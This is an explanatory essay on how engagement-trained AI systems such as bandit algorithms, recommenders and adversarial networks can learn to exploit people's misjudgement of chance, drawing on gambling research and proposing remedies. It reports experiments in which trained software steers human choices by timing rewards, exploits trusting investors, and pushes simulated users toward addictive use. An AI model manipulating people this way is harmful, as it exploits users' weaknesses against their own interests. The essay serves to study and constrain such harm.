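# AI products that exploit people's misjudgement of chance, and what gambling and loot box rules offer for constraining them

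## How people misjudge chance and respond to unpredictable rewards

Many people will pay more for a small chance of a large prize than that chance is worth on average. People and animals also tend to keep repeating an action that is rewarded only occasionally. Lotteries, racetracks and slot machines earn money from both tendencies. AI products may come to do the same, even if nobody designed them for gambling.

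The worry is about products that learn from their users. A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos, games or goods to show each person. Companies often judge these systems and chatbots by engagement, which is measured use of the product, such as time spent, messages sent and return visits. Training changes the system's policy, its learned rule for choosing what to show or say to a user in a given state, and changes that raise engagement tend to stay. If long odds and unpredictable rewards keep people in the product, training could lead a policy to supply them even though nobody set that as an aim.

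Distorted judgement of chance differs from learned persistence, though discussions often conflate them. Someone with distorted judgement treats a 1% chance as though it were 5%, or believes that a losing machine is due to pay out. Learned persistence comes from intermittent reward, where an action is rewarded only some of the time, and it requires no false belief. A pigeon trained this way will peck a key thousands of times after the food has stopped. Regulators need different remedies for the two. Publishing the odds may correct a mistaken belief, but it helps less when a person knows the odds and still gives them too much weight, and perhaps not at all when a person acts from habit.

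### How small chances gain weight

Psychologists use the term probability weighting for treating a stated chance as larger or smaller than it is when choosing. The standard formula comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, the revised version of their theory of how people choose between risks. For a chance p of winning, the weight is

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

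where g controls the bend of the curve. At g = 1 the weight equals the chance. Tversky and Kahneman estimated g separately for each person they tested and found a median of 0.61 for gains.

With that value, a 1% chance counts in the choice as if it were about 5.5%. Raising 0.01 and 0.99 to the power 0.61 gives 0.0603 and 0.9939. Their sum, 1.0541, becomes 1.0903 when raised to the power 1/0.61, and dividing 0.0603 by 1.0903 gives about 0.055. The same steps turn a 10% chance into about 19%, not quite double, and a 0.1% chance into about 1.4%, a fourteenfold increase. Above roughly one in three the distortion reverses, and a 90% chance counts as only 71%.

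The data behind the curve came from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each completed three one-hour sessions at a computer. They chose between a gamble and each of a list of sure amounts, then did the same with a finer list to narrow down the sum at which they would switch. The median switching point was $10 for a 1% chance of $200, which is worth $2 on average, and $12 for a 1% chance of $400, which is worth $4. The students priced the gamble above its average payout in 78% of cases when the chance of a gain was 10% or less, and below it in 88% of cases when the chance was 50% or more.

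The price depends on both the weight and how much people value the prize, and each extra dollar adds a little less value than the one before. Tversky and Kahneman modelled this by raising the prize to the power 0.88. Combining the two, the theory predicts a price of about $7.50 for the 1% chance of $200, rather less than the students gave.

The formula is less reliable for chances as small as a jackpot's. Tversky and Kahneman described the fit as reasonably good for chances between 5% and 95%, so the weights for 1% and 0.1% fall outside that range. They also warned that people may greatly overweight a very small chance or ignore it altogether, and a designer or regulator cannot use the curve to predict which will happen at one in ten thousand. Responses also varied between people and between sessions. One of the 25 students chose the risky option for small-chance gains only 16% of the time,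 and prices for the same gamble in different sessions correlated at only 0.55. The formula therefore describes a tendency in a population and would be a poor guide to a single user. The weight also differs from a belief about the odds, since a student who priced the 1% chance at $10 could see the 1% figure on the screen.

### Longshots at the racetrack

A longshot preference means favouring a small chance of a large prize over a safer option of equal or higher average value. Horse racing provides unusually good evidence of it outside the laboratory because people place millions of bets with real money. *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) used records of all 6.4 million horse starts in United States races from 1992 to 2001. Bets on horses at odds of 100/1 or longer lost about 61% of the stake, compared with 23% for bets placed at random and 5.5% for bets on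 the favourite in every race. The same pattern appears in British and Australian data and in American studies going back to 1949, though two studies of racing in Hong Kong did not find it.

Bettors could produce this pattern without misjudging the chances. They might know the chances and enjoy risk, or the story they could tell after a win at 100/1. Economists can model this by assuming that the value bettors place on a win grows faster than the sum won. Returns on ordinary bets on the winner can't distinguish this explanation from misjudgement, because either one can be fitted to them exactly with a suitable curve.

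Snowberg and Wolfers got round this by using compound bets such as the exacta, in which the bettor must name the first and second horses in order. Suppose one horse is at 4/1 and another at 9/1. Simple bets in that range all lose about 18% of the stake on average, so the misperception account implies that bettors judge both horses about equally well. An exacta on the two should then return much the same whichever horse the bettor puts first. But if bettors love risk, they should accept a worse return for putting the 9/1 horse first, because that order is less likely. The two accounts, once fitted to the simple bets, therefore predict different exacta prices.

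Across 197,551 exactas, which require the first two horses in order, the misperception account's price predictions were off by 28.0% on average and the risk-love account's by 34.3%. For trifectas, which require the first three horses in order, the errors were 57.4% and 100%. A stricter test compared the payouts on exactas with those on quinellas, bets on the same two horses in either order, and used each account to infer which of the two had won. The misperception account's inferences tended to match the real results, while the risk-love account's tended to contradict them.

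That is good evidence against a simple taste for risk, but weaker evidence for false belief than the word "misperception" implies. Snowberg and Wolfers concede that neither of their labels is particularly accurate. Their curve of misjudged chances could equally reflect a preference for certain types of gamble, just as Tversky and Kahneman's students overweighted a chance even though they could read it off the screen. The result also depends on bettors judging a compound bet one stage at a time. If they had misjudged the chance of the whole combination in a single step, their prices would have looked like those of risk-lovers. Still, people pay heavily for long odds, and the theory that they get fair value in excitement is hard to reconcile with the prices.

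### Odds that people read and odds that they learn

Whether a small chance of a large prize attracts people depends a good deal on how they learn the odds. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa a set of choices between gambles. Half the students read the prizes and the odds. The other half saw two buttons and no description. Each click drew one outcome at random from the gamble behind the button, and the students could click as often as they liked before making a single choice for real money.

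People overweight rare events when someone describes the odds and often underweight them when they learn the odds by trying, a difference researchers call the description-experience gap. In one problem, students chose between a 10% chance of 32 points and a certain 3 points. Among those who read the odds, 48% took the longshot, compared with 20% of those who learned the odds by clicking. When the choice was between a 2.5% chance of 32 points and a 25% chance of 3, the shares were 64% and 12%. The longshot had a slightly higher average value in both problems, so taking it was not a mistake, and the evidence is the difference between the groups. The gap also appeared with rare losses. When the choice was between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, 36% of those who read the odds gambled, compared with 72% of those who learned them by clicking.

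Small samples explain much of this. The students stopped after a median of 15 clicks, about seven on each button, and a one-in-ten prize has nearly an even chance of never appearing in seven draws. In the problem with the 10% prize, 18 of the 25 students never saw it. Of the 19 students who saw the prize less often than its odds implied, 1 chose the longshot, compared with 4 of the 6 who saw it at least as often as expected. Those groups are tiny, but the pattern held across all the problems with rare prizes, where the rates were 23% and 58%. Recent draws also counted for more, since average payoffs in the second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

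Researchers disagree about whether unlucky samples fully explain the gap. Fox and Hadar suggested that sampling error explains it, but Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that people underweight rare events beyond what sampling error would produce. The answer changes little for someone examining a product, since real users have unlucky samples too.

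The gap affects which users a longshot will attract. An advertised jackpot, or the published odds on a loot box (a game item with random contents, often paid for), puts a newcomer in the position of the students who read the odds, and the newcomer gives the small chance too much weight. Users' estimates then diverge with experience. If each try has a 1% chance of winning the prize, about 82% of users will not have won it after 20 tries, and on this evidence most of them will come to treat it as rarer than it is. The other 18% will have won, so the prize will seem more common to them than it is, and they are the most likely to keep choosing it. Controlling who wins early would therefore give a company some control over who overestimates the odds.

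### Reward schedules and persistence

Experience may teach most people to discount rare prizes, yet many keep playing. Research on reward schedules, the rules that set the timing, frequency and size of rewards, partly explains why. At Harvard in the early 1950s, Ferster and Skinner put hungry pigeons in boxes where a circuit determined which pecks at a key produced grain. *Schedules of Reinforcement* (Ferster and Skinner, 1957) described four basic schedules. A fixed-ratio schedule gives a reward after a set number of responses, such as every hundredth. A variable-ratio schedule gives one after an unpredictable number of responses that varies around an average. Interval schedules reward the first response after a certain time has passed. That time is constant on a fixed-interval schedule and unpredictable on a variable-interval one.

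Ferster and Skinner moved the same birds between a variable ratio averaging 360 pecks per reward and a fixed ratio of exactly 360. On the variable schedule, one bird could sustain around seven pecks a second in a good session. On the fixed schedule, it began to pause after each reward. One run of 360 pecks took 45 minutes, and at the end of the third session the bird managed only 250 pecks in 70 minutes. Returning to the variable schedule removed the long pauses. Both schedules required 360 pecks per reward on average, but just after a reward, a bird on the fixed schedule always had another 360 pecks to go, while a bird on the variable schedule might earn another reward with its next peck.

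Frequent reward might explain the fast pecking on variable ratios, since a bird that pecks faster also eats more often. To check, Ferster and Skinner wired two boxes together so that the birds in them could eat equally often. One bird worked on a variable ratio, and each time it earned grain, the other bird's next peck also produced grain, however few pecks that bird had made. By the fourth session, the bird on the variable ratio was pecking two to three times a second and its partner less than once. The link between pecking more and getting more food drove the higher rate. A second pair did not repeat the result cleanly, because the bird on the variable ratio slowed down, met a requirement of 1,980 pecks and stopped pecking for the rest of the session.

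Pigeons stop pecking altogether when the average number of pecks required for a reward rises too high. Ferster and Skinner reached an average of 360 only by starting at about 40 or 50 and raising it over 16 sessions. Even then, one of their two birds never settled into sustained pecking and worked in bursts with pauses. Unpredictable rewards held the pigeons best when they were frequent at first and gradually became rarer, so unpredictability alone does not guarantee persistence.

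Pigeons trained on a variable-ratio schedule can keep pecking thousands of times after rewards are withdrawn, a procedure psychologists call extinction. One pigeon that had been rewarded once every 110 pecks on average made about 3,000 more at nearly its old rate before it slowed. Others made 7,000 or 8,000 before falling to a very low rate. In *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (*American Scientist*, 1957), Skinner reported that another bird pecked 73,000 times in the first four and a half hours without food. That bird had been on a fixed ratio of 900, so the figure shows the effect of sparse rewards rather than unpredictable ones. In the same article, Skinner called the variable-ratio schedule "the heart of all gambling devices and systems" and noted that animals on such schedules will work at a net loss.

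Slow extinction can make sense without any error about chance. If every action has been rewarded, a single failure shows that something has changed. But if one action in ten has been rewarded at random, there is a 35% chance that the next ten will all fail even if nothing has changed. A person or pigeon that carries on may be reasoning sensibly from poor evidence.

Human studies support the basic effect, with complications. In *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others*, James, O'Malley and Tunney (2016) had 122 people at the University of Nottingham play a simulated slot machine on which either 30% or 70% of plays won. On each turn, players could gamble 3p or skip. Once a player had banked £10, the machine stopped paying out without warning for the last 50 turns. Players used to the 30% machine kept gambling for longer during these turns, and those who had also waited ten seconds between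 plays, rather than three, persisted longest. More impulsive players also persisted longer.

Unlike a casino machine, even the experiment's 30% machine paid out more than it took. A mechanical three-reel machine keeps a margin for the house and, by the figure James and colleagues cite, pays out on only 9% of plays. The two groups in the experiment also had very different amounts of practice. On the payoffs described, a player who gambled every turn would need about 250 plays to bank £10 on the 30% machine and about 75 on the other. Some of the 30% group's greater persistence may therefore come from longer habit rather than rarer rewards.

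Hochman and Erev (2013), in *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*, are more sceptical about how far the effect reaches. Most early demonstrations compared separate groups of people in laboratories. When researchers tested the same people under both continuous and intermittent reward, or studied workplaces, intermittent reward mostly made performance worse; tree planters, for example, planted less under it. In their own experiment, Hochman and Erev made individual rewards larger on the intermittent schedule so that both schedules paid the same total. Intermittent reward made people more likely to keep choosing the rewarded button after payment stopped, but less likely to choose it while payment continued, and the second effect was much larger. In a further experiment, the overall effect of intermittent reward was negative when people had a good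 alternative and positive when they did not.

A reliable reward often produces more use while it lasts, so any claim that unpredictable rewards always increase use should be qualified. Intermittent rewards work better when rewards become scarce or stop, and when the user has little else to turn to, so lonely or bored users are a greater concern than average users.

### Near misses, losses presented as wins and false beliefs

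Gambling products add features that change how an outcome looks without changing the odds. One is the near miss, a loss that looks close to a win. In the slot task in *Cognitive distortions and gambling near-misses in Internet Gaming Disorder*, the player picks one of six icons, and a near miss occurs when the reel stops one position away from it. If a reel has six equally likely positions, two are next to the winning one, so near misses would occur twice as often as wins by chance alone. Slot machine makers can design their machines to raise that proportion further.

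Writers on gambling commonly say that near misses keep people playing. A few experiments support this, mostly ones that measured how long people kept playing after wins had stopped. The experiments in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* did not reproduce that result, and eight earlier, less-cited papers had also found no reliable effect. One of the new experiments also cast doubt on the method, because how long people played after the last win did not reliably show whether a signal works as a reward. Near misses may still affect which machine a person picks or how much they bet. On current evidence, finding near misses in a product is a reason to examine it more closely, but not proof that they prolong use.

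A slot machine presents a loss as a win when it plays celebratory lights and music for a payout smaller than the stake. For example, a player who spreads a dollar over many lines and gets 40 cents back has lost 60 cents. In *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines*, Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2010) measured the sweat response of novices playing a commercial machine. The response to these outcomes was similar to the response to real wins, and stronger than the response to ordinary losses. The study measured arousal, so it doesn't show whether the players miscounted their money.

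The gambler's fallacy is the belief that independent chance events even out in the short run, so a number that has just come up is less likely to come up again. *The "Gambler's Fallacy" in Lottery Play* (Clotfelter and Cook, 1993) found that the money staked on a number in Maryland's daily lottery game dropped sharply just after that number won and took several months to recover. On a slot machine, the same reasoning makes a win seem due after a run of losses.

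Whether it is a fallacy to think a reward is due after a long run of losses depends on the schedule. Ferster and Skinner's variable ratio schedule, which averaged 360 pecks per reward, had an upper limit of 720, so a bird that had pecked 700 times without grain was close to a reward. James and colleagues explain that gambling machines normally run on a special kind of variable ratio schedule, with the same chance of winning on every play and no upper limit. If that chance is 9%, about one player in seventeen will lose all of their first 30 plays, and their chance on the next play will still be 9%. A digital product can use either kind of schedule, and users cannot tell which from the screen.

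The illusion of control is the tendency to overestimate how much one's actions affect an outcome. James and colleagues tested for it after the slot game by asking the same players to treat imaginary patients with an experimental drug. Eighty per cent of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, which was meant to make it look effective even though it did nothing. The researchers expected a stronger illusion in players who had waited longer between gambles, but did not find one. The only clear trend was that players judged the drug more accurately as the task went on. Other studies that James and colleagues review found stronger illusions in problem gamblers, but these cannot show whether gambling causes the illusion or people prone to it take up gambling.

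## How a system trained on engagement can learn to exploit chance

The makers of a slot machine choose its odds and prizes before anyone plays. A system trained on engagement can reach a similar reward schedule by trial and error, without anyone choosing it. The simplest software that works this way is a bandit algorithm, named after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for slot machines. It tries a list of options on users and keeps an estimate of how much people use the product after seeing each one.

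### From objective to behaviour

Imagine a game that hands out credits, whose owners let the software choose among several ways of paying them. The owners give it one number to raise, plays per session. For each schedule, the software stores an estimate of that number. When a user arrives, it usually applies the schedule with the highest estimate. Perhaps one time in ten it picks a schedule at random, so that it keeps collecting evidence on the others. After the session it updates the estimate for the schedule it used:

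new estimate = old estimate + a × (plays recorded − old estimate)

Here a is a small step size, such as 0.1. At that value, an estimate of 2 plays rises to 3 if the next user makes 12, and falls again if several users in a row quit right away. After thousands of sessions, each estimate is close to the average number of plays its schedule produces, and most users get the schedule that produces the most.

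This program contains nothing about gambling or psychology. It stores one estimate per schedule, and a programmer reading the code would find no intention to exploit anyone. But if users' psychology leads them to play more when the odds are long, the estimate for long odds rises. The program would respond in the same way if better puzzles led them to play more.

Larger systems can replace the short list of estimates with a neural network that takes a user's history as input. The network can then produce adaptive odds, which are chances of reward that change with what the system has recorded or predicted about the user. It could learn, for instance, to reward newcomers often and regulars rarely. But training can only find reward schedules that the system can produce. A game can set its odds of reward directly. A feed has looser control, through the order in which it shows good and dull posts,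 and a language model trained on user feedback has some control through its replies.

### Four schedules with the same average payout

Suppose the game has four schedules, each costing the company an average of one credit per play. The table applies Tversky and Kahneman's median weighting curve to each chance and raises each prize to the power 0.88, as they did. The product of the two is the schedule's value to a user who reads the odds.

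| Schedule | Weight of the chance | Value to a user who reads the odds | Users with no prize after 30 plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 credit for certain | 100% | 1.0 | none |
| 10 credits at 10% | 19% | 1.4 | 4% |
| 100 credits at 1% | 5.5% | 3.2 | 74% |
| 1,000 credits at 0.1% | 1.4% | 6.3 | 97% |

Reversing the 0.88 exponent converts a value of 6.3 into about 8 credits for certain. On these figures, a user would turn down a sure 7 credits for a play that returns 1 credit on average. If people use the product more when they value its schedule more, the software's estimate for the 0.1% schedule rises above the others, and the software assigns most new users to it.

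Now suppose users judge the game by what they have won. After 30 plays, 97% of those on the 0.1% schedule have never won the prize, and to them the game looks like one that pays nothing. On the 10% schedule, only 4% have never won. To combine the two effects crudely, suppose that initial interest is proportional to the value in the table and that only users who have won at least once keep playing. The scores become 1.0 for the certain credit, 1.35 for the 10% schedule, 0.83 for the 1% schedule and 0.19 for the 0.1% schedule. If the same software were scored on lasting use, it would settle on frequent small wins.

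So the period over which a company measures use can determine which habit its software exploits. A policy that takes account of each user's history could exploit more than one. It could show newcomers the jackpot, give them small prizes often in the first sessions and then make the prizes less frequent, much as Ferster and Skinner did to keep their pigeons pecking.

The example applies one median curve to everyone, assumes people value game credits like dollars, and leaves out any price for playing. The 6.3 is the least reliable number in the table because so small a chance is outside the range where the curve fitted well. The formula also can't combine stated odds with a record of losses, and a user who sees the jackpot advertised at every play has both.

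### Experiments in steering choices by timing rewards

Researchers have directly tested whether software can steer people through the timing of rewards. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) set up a task in which a person chooses between two buttons 100 times and learns after each choice whether it earned a small reward. The designer of the reward schedule must assign exactly 25 rewards to each button, and tries to get people to press one of them, the target, as often as possible. A person who pressed at random would choose the target 50% of the time. Because both buttons are assigned the same number of rewards, any preference for the target has to come from timing.

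Dan and Loewenstein started with simulated players that followed Q-learning, a standard model in which the player estimates each button's payoff from past results and tends to press the better one. A simple plan, with all the target button's rewards at the start and all the other button's at the end, led these players to choose the target 55% of the time. A computer search using the Q-learning model found a sequence, among about 6 × 10^46 permitted ones, that raised the figure to 64%. A neural network that placed each reward in response to the player's earlier choices reached 70%. Both gains depended on having the right model of the player. When Dan and Loewenstein designed schedules for a different model and ran them on the Q-learning players, the figures fell to 53% and 52%, below the simple plan's 55%.

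Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, then trained a system to steer people in the same task. They first fitted a neural network to the choices of 484 people who had played without interference, so that it could predict a person's next press from the presses and rewards so far. Next they trained a second network, the adversary, against this simulated person. The adversary scored a point whenever the simulated person pressed the target. It started with no theory of human weakness and learned by trial and error where to place the 25 rewards on each side.

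When 157 people recruited online played against the adversary, they chose the target 70% of the time on average, compared with 76.4% for the simulated person, so the adversary was somewhat less effective against real people. In simulations, its tactics resembled the reward schedules described in the previous section. It rewarded the target on every trial at first, then switched to partial reinforcement, which saved rewards for later while hardly changing the player's choices. When the player chose the other button, it briefly rewarded the target more often. It placed the other button's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to press that button, so most of them went unseen. With players who tended to alternate, it put a reward on the other button the turn after they had tried it without success, when they had gone back to the target.

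Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversary on a simulated person because training it directly on people would have taken too many trials and too much waiting. A company with millions of daily users has far less of this difficulty, because it can learn from live sessions or fit a model of its users to the logs it already holds.

Dan and Loewenstein had meanwhile opened their task to other researchers as a competition. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) reported that their entry beat every other algorithm submitted. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people. The 262 who faced one of two near-identical versions of the winning algorithm chose the target 69.8% of the time. The more successful version beat the leading fixed sequence by 3 to 8 percentage points.

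The winning algorithm was written by hand and relied on regular rewards. It rewarded every second press of the target button at first, then every third, fourth and fifth, and then more often again towards the end. If a player tried the other button, the pattern paused until they returned to the target. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues reasoned that people like to find and follow a pattern, and dislike losing one. The researchers can't tell from their data whether players valued the predictability, the feeling of control or the lower risk. Following the pattern also lost players rewards. They collected about 25 each, no more than random pressing would have brought, while those who divided their presses fairly evenly earned 28.

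This result complicates the idea that unpredictability is what keeps people engaged. Two very different methods, one trained and one written by hand, reached about 70%, and the hand-written one used a schedule that players could follow. An investigator who searched a product only for variable-ratio schedules might therefore miss a pattern that works just as well. Both methods rewarded players generously at first and then less often, and both hid the rewards of the alternative.

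The software controlled both buttons, so it could arrange for people to find nothing when they tried the other one. This limits how far the results apply outside the laboratory. A company has the same control inside its own product, for example over two game modes or two kinds of post, but it can't time the rewards of a rival app or an evening with friends. Each reward was also only one cent, the task ended after 100 choices, and the designers had picked the target in advance. The experiments show that timing alone can shift choices substantially, but they didn't measure how much longer anyone would use a product.

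### How much a seller could gain from long odds

In the four-schedule example, the value to the user rises each time the odds lengthen tenfold, and under the formula this growth never stops. For a very small chance p, the weight is close to p^0.61. A prize of 1/p credits keeps the average payout at one credit, and its value is (1/p)^0.88. Multiplying the weight by the prize's value gives p^(−0.27), which increases without limit as p shrinks.

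Azevedo and Gottlieb (2012) proved a general result of this kind in *Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences*. A firm that cares only about its average profit can make that profit as large as it likes by offering gambles to people who choose as prospect theory describes. The result holds under conditions that virtually every version of the theory in the literature satisfies. For any gamble on offer, there is another that gives the firm a higher average profit and that the consumer prefers at the moment of choice. The usual economic models of monopoly and competition then have no stable outcome, because some firm can always gain by offering a more extreme gamble.

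Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a loss counts about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. With that figure, the user in the example would pay up to about 3.2 credits for the 0.1% chance of 1,000 credits, which returns 1 credit on average. They would pay up to about 28 credits for a one-in-a-million chance of a million credits, which has the same average return.

No real market looks like this, so the result is perhaps a sign that the formulas fail at the extremes. People may ignore a one-in-a-million chance, as Tversky and Kahneman warned, and a firm has to be able to pay the prize. Liu, Miller and Psomas, in *Risk Robust Mechanism Design for a Prospect Theoretic Buyer*, start from the same observation, that a seller can build extreme lotteries that look attractive to a mildly optimistic buyer. For a learning system, the extreme case matters less than the gains on the way to it. Software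 that can lengthen the odds in small steps would record a gain at each step until users stopped responding or the prize became too expensive. Expense is less of a limit when prizes exist only inside a game, since a rare virtual item need cost no more to make than a common one.

### Why people break their own plans to stop

Most products offer a long series of small chances rather than a single long-odds ticket, and a user can in principle stop after any of them. In *A Model of Casino Gambling* (2009; published in *Management Science* in 2012), Barberis used prospect theory to explain why someone might enter such a series and then fail to stop as planned.

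In the model, a visitor can take up to five bets, each with an even chance of winning or losing $10, and can leave after any of them. A single bet is unattractive because the loss counts for more than the gain. But if the visitor plans to continue while winning and leave once behind, the five bets together become something like a lottery ticket, with small likely losses and a 1 in 32 chance of winning $50. On the weighting curve used above, that chance of about 3% is weighted as if it were 10%.

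Once the visitor has won four times, reaching $50 takes one more even bet, but the visitor weights that 50% chance as only 42%. With prizes raised to the power 0.88, leaving with $40 is worth 25.7 and betting again for $50 or $30 is worth 24.7, so the visitor leaves despite having planned to stay. After four losses, the same numbers apply with a minus sign. Leaving $40 down is worth −25.7 and betting again is worth −24.7, before counting the extra weight that losses carry, so the visitor stays despite having planned to leave. The visitor's tastes haven't changed, but a chance that was small and overweighted on arrival has become moderate by the time of the decision.

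People's response to this problem depends on whether they foresee it. In the model, naive visitors don't foresee it, so they enter the casino and chase their losses. Visitors who foresee it but can't commit to limits in advance stay at home. Others do commit, for instance by bringing little cash and leaving their bank card behind. When Barberis modelled competition between casinos and lotteries, the casinos lost money on the visitors who could commit and made it back from the naive ones.

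The model does not describe everyone. With Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, the visitor refuses the five-bet casino and is barely willing to enter one with many more rounds, which is consistent with most Americans not visiting a casino in a given year. Barberis also suspects that the pleasure of gambling matters at least as much as probability weighting. But a wider range of people are willing to start when more rounds are available, and an app never closes. In a later version of the theory with no time limit, Ebert and Strack found that a naive gambler never stops. *Randomized Strategies and Prospect Theory in a Dynamic Context* (2014) showed that the gambler may stop if allowed to decide partly at random, so Ebert and Strack's prediction depends on a technical detail.

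The central prediction has held up well against data. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023) studied about 190,000 traders at an online brokerage that required them to state, when opening each position, how large a gain or loss would make them sell. Most set a smaller limit for losses than for gains. After losses, they changed the loss limit to allow a larger loss, and after gains, they sold before reaching the gain limit.

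The same pattern appeared in experiments with 2,621 people who could accept or refuse a series of fair bets. More than 80% of the plans were to stop after losing and carry on after winning, and the average limit for gains was more than three times the limit for losses. In practice, people were more likely to stop after a win than after a loss. They were also more willing to start when they could bind themselves to a plan. Limits they could override attracted just as many people as binding ones, but most people who had limits they could override broke them. A spending or time limit that a user can lift with one tap may therefore bring in cautious users without protecting them.

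A system trained on time spent can learn to exploit people's misjudgement of chance without needing to represent it. If people keep playing after a run of losses, the logs will contain long sessions after such runs, and training will favour whatever leads to those sessions.

### What could prevent it

Companies sometimes say they optimise for whether users keep returning over months, instead of for minutes of use today. In the four-schedule example, this change moves the software from the 0.1% schedule to the 10% one, which spares users the worst longshot but still rewards them intermittently. Retention also can't distinguish a contented user from one who wants to stop and can't, so a person who loses money in the same game every week for a year scores highly. Results over a year also arrive too slowly to guide software that a company updates every day, so engineers use a quicker proxy, such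 as whether the user returns tomorrow, and the system learns to increase that proxy. Some games already match players with opponents to minimise quitting, which makes continued play the explicit target.

A better safeguard is that users learn the odds and leave, and for simple longshots this may be the main one. It is weakest for people with few alternatives, the group in which Hochman and Erev found that intermittent rewards increased persistence. Measuring use by plays per active user, as is common, can also hide the departures. If 1,000 people start on the 0.1% schedule, about 970 will have won nothing after 30 plays. If most of them leave, the average will cover only those who remain, some of whom won early and overrate their chances. The schedule will look more successful than it is, and software trained on that average will keep using it.

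Limiting a system's control over rewards protects users less than one might expect. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained could not change how many rewards each button received, and it still reached 70%. A poor model of the user did weaken such systems. An adversary trained against Q-learning players reached only about 58% against the simulated person, and the one trained for people reached 55% against Q-learning players. A service with few users and sparse records would probably struggle to find an effective schedule. A large platform has many users and ample records, so this protection is weakest on the services that the most people use.

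The most direct remedy is to change what the system is trained to maximize. Some of the best evidence that this works comes from an experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues, who used the same learning method to train two software partners for a trust game. In each of ten rounds, a human investor received 20 units and could send any part of them to the partner. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the partner decided how much to return. One partner earned points for what it kept. It repaid generously at first, which led people to send more, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The other partner lost points for any gap between the two players' total earnings. The experimenters trained both against the same simulated investor and tested them on 209 and 155 people, respectively. The first made larger profits, and the second left a smaller gap in earnings.

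For a product, the simplest version subtracts a penalty:

score = use − k × harm

where k sets how much harm counts. A narrow penalty has an obvious weakness. Suppose the owners of the four-schedule game take 4 points off the 0.1% schedule, which brings it down from 6.3 to 2.3. The software then moves to the 1% schedule, at 3.2, which is also a longshot. To bring users to the certain credit, the penalty would have to fall on every schedule in proportion to how far people overvalue it, and someone would have to measure that.

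Measuring harm is the harder problem in general. One possible measure comes from the work on broken plans, where Heimer and colleagues found support for treating people's advance plans as the better guide to what they want. A company could ask users how much they intend to play and count any use beyond that as harm. If someone plans 20 plays and makes 50, the score is 50 − 30k, where k is the weight on harm. With k at 1, the extra plays add nothing to the score, and with k at 2, the session scores −10. But a system trained this way might learn to steer users toward planning more plays, so it could not be allowed to control how users are asked about their plans.

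Research on recommenders that take addiction into account is at an early stage. In *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025) simulated users and a recommender that learned from each other. The recommender was a bandit algorithm that chose among four kinds of content. It gained points when a user accepted a suggestion, and it gave recent responses more weight than old ones. Each user combined habits learned from past rewards with planning based on an internal model of the consequences. In the simulation, short use brought moderate rewards with few drawbacks, while prolonged use risked harmful after-effects.

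The recommender found the content that users responded to most and pushed them towards addictive use. It had no instruction to do so and earned points only from their responses. Users who relied more on planning were less likely to become addicted. When Bolis and colleagues hid the healthy state from users, many more became addicted, including those who relied on planning for half of each decision.

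Bolis and colleagues simulated artificial users in a world of only a few states, and they count any user who fails to find the best strategy as addicted, which is far from a clinical definition. Their simulations describe the problem better than they test a cure, because the recommender had no penalty for overuse. They do suggest why telling users the odds may not be enough. A person can plan well and still go wrong if the product makes it hard to see what life without it would be like.

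The records a system uses to find susceptible moments could also be used to interrupt them. *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (Eken, Solak and colleagues, 2026) describes treatment tools that use behavioural logs and sensor data to predict cravings or relapse and offer help at that moment. A feed trained on engagement may need to make much the same prediction about when a person will find it hard to stop. A company that can make this prediction to keep people engaged can also make it to help them stop, and would have difficulty arguing that it had no means of knowing which users were at risk.

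## Where feeds, games and betting apps reward users by chance

Feeds, games and betting apps all reward people by chance, but the companies behind them differ in how much they control the odds. A bookmaker sets the terms of a bet, whereas the number of likes on a post depends mostly on other users. An inspector needs to know what the company controls, because a company can exploit chance only where it influences the odds or chooses when users see the result.

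In the table, "shown" means an experiment or published figures support the claim. "Plausible" means the mechanism fits what psychologists know, but nobody seems to have isolated it in a real product. "Alleged" means the claim rests on accusations.

| Feature | Reward | What is random | Who or what sets the odds | Exploitation of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video feed | A video the viewer enjoys | Whether the next one is good | The recommender, within the supply of videos | Plausible |
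| Pull-to-refresh | New posts | Whether anything new appears | Other users and the ranking software | Plausible |
| Dating-app swipes | A match | Whether the other person also swiped yes | Other users and the software that orders profiles | Plausible |
| Likes | Approval | How many come, and when | Other users, and the recommender through reach | Plausible |
| Notifications | News from other people | When they come and whether they matter | Other users and the software that times them | Plausible |
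| Creator reach | A large audience | How many people see a post | The recommender, and sometimes staff | Plausible |
| Matchmaking | A win | The opponent and the result | The matchmaking software | Shown in simulation only |
| Multi-leg bets | A large payout | Sports results | The bookmaker | High cost shown, personal targeting alleged |
| Trading-app prize draws | A prize | The draw | The app's owner | Shown to raise trading in an experiment |

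### Feeds that mix good and bad videos

TikTok's For You feed plays one recommended video after another. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) uses records of 9.2 million views donated by 347 users, who left 55% of the videos before the end. People sometimes leave a video they like, but a swipe clearly brings up a good video only some of the time, which makes good videos an intermittent reward.

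TikTok can't remove all of this unevenness. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) used software that analysed the content of videos to predict whether a user would watch more than 10% of each one, and the predictions were right 70% of the time. TikTok has far more data and can probably do better, but people's moods vary too much for any system to always predict correctly. The same study found that recommendations did not reflect what a user had just done. On this evidence, TikTok's feed reacted more slowly than the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained, though it could still adapt between sessions.

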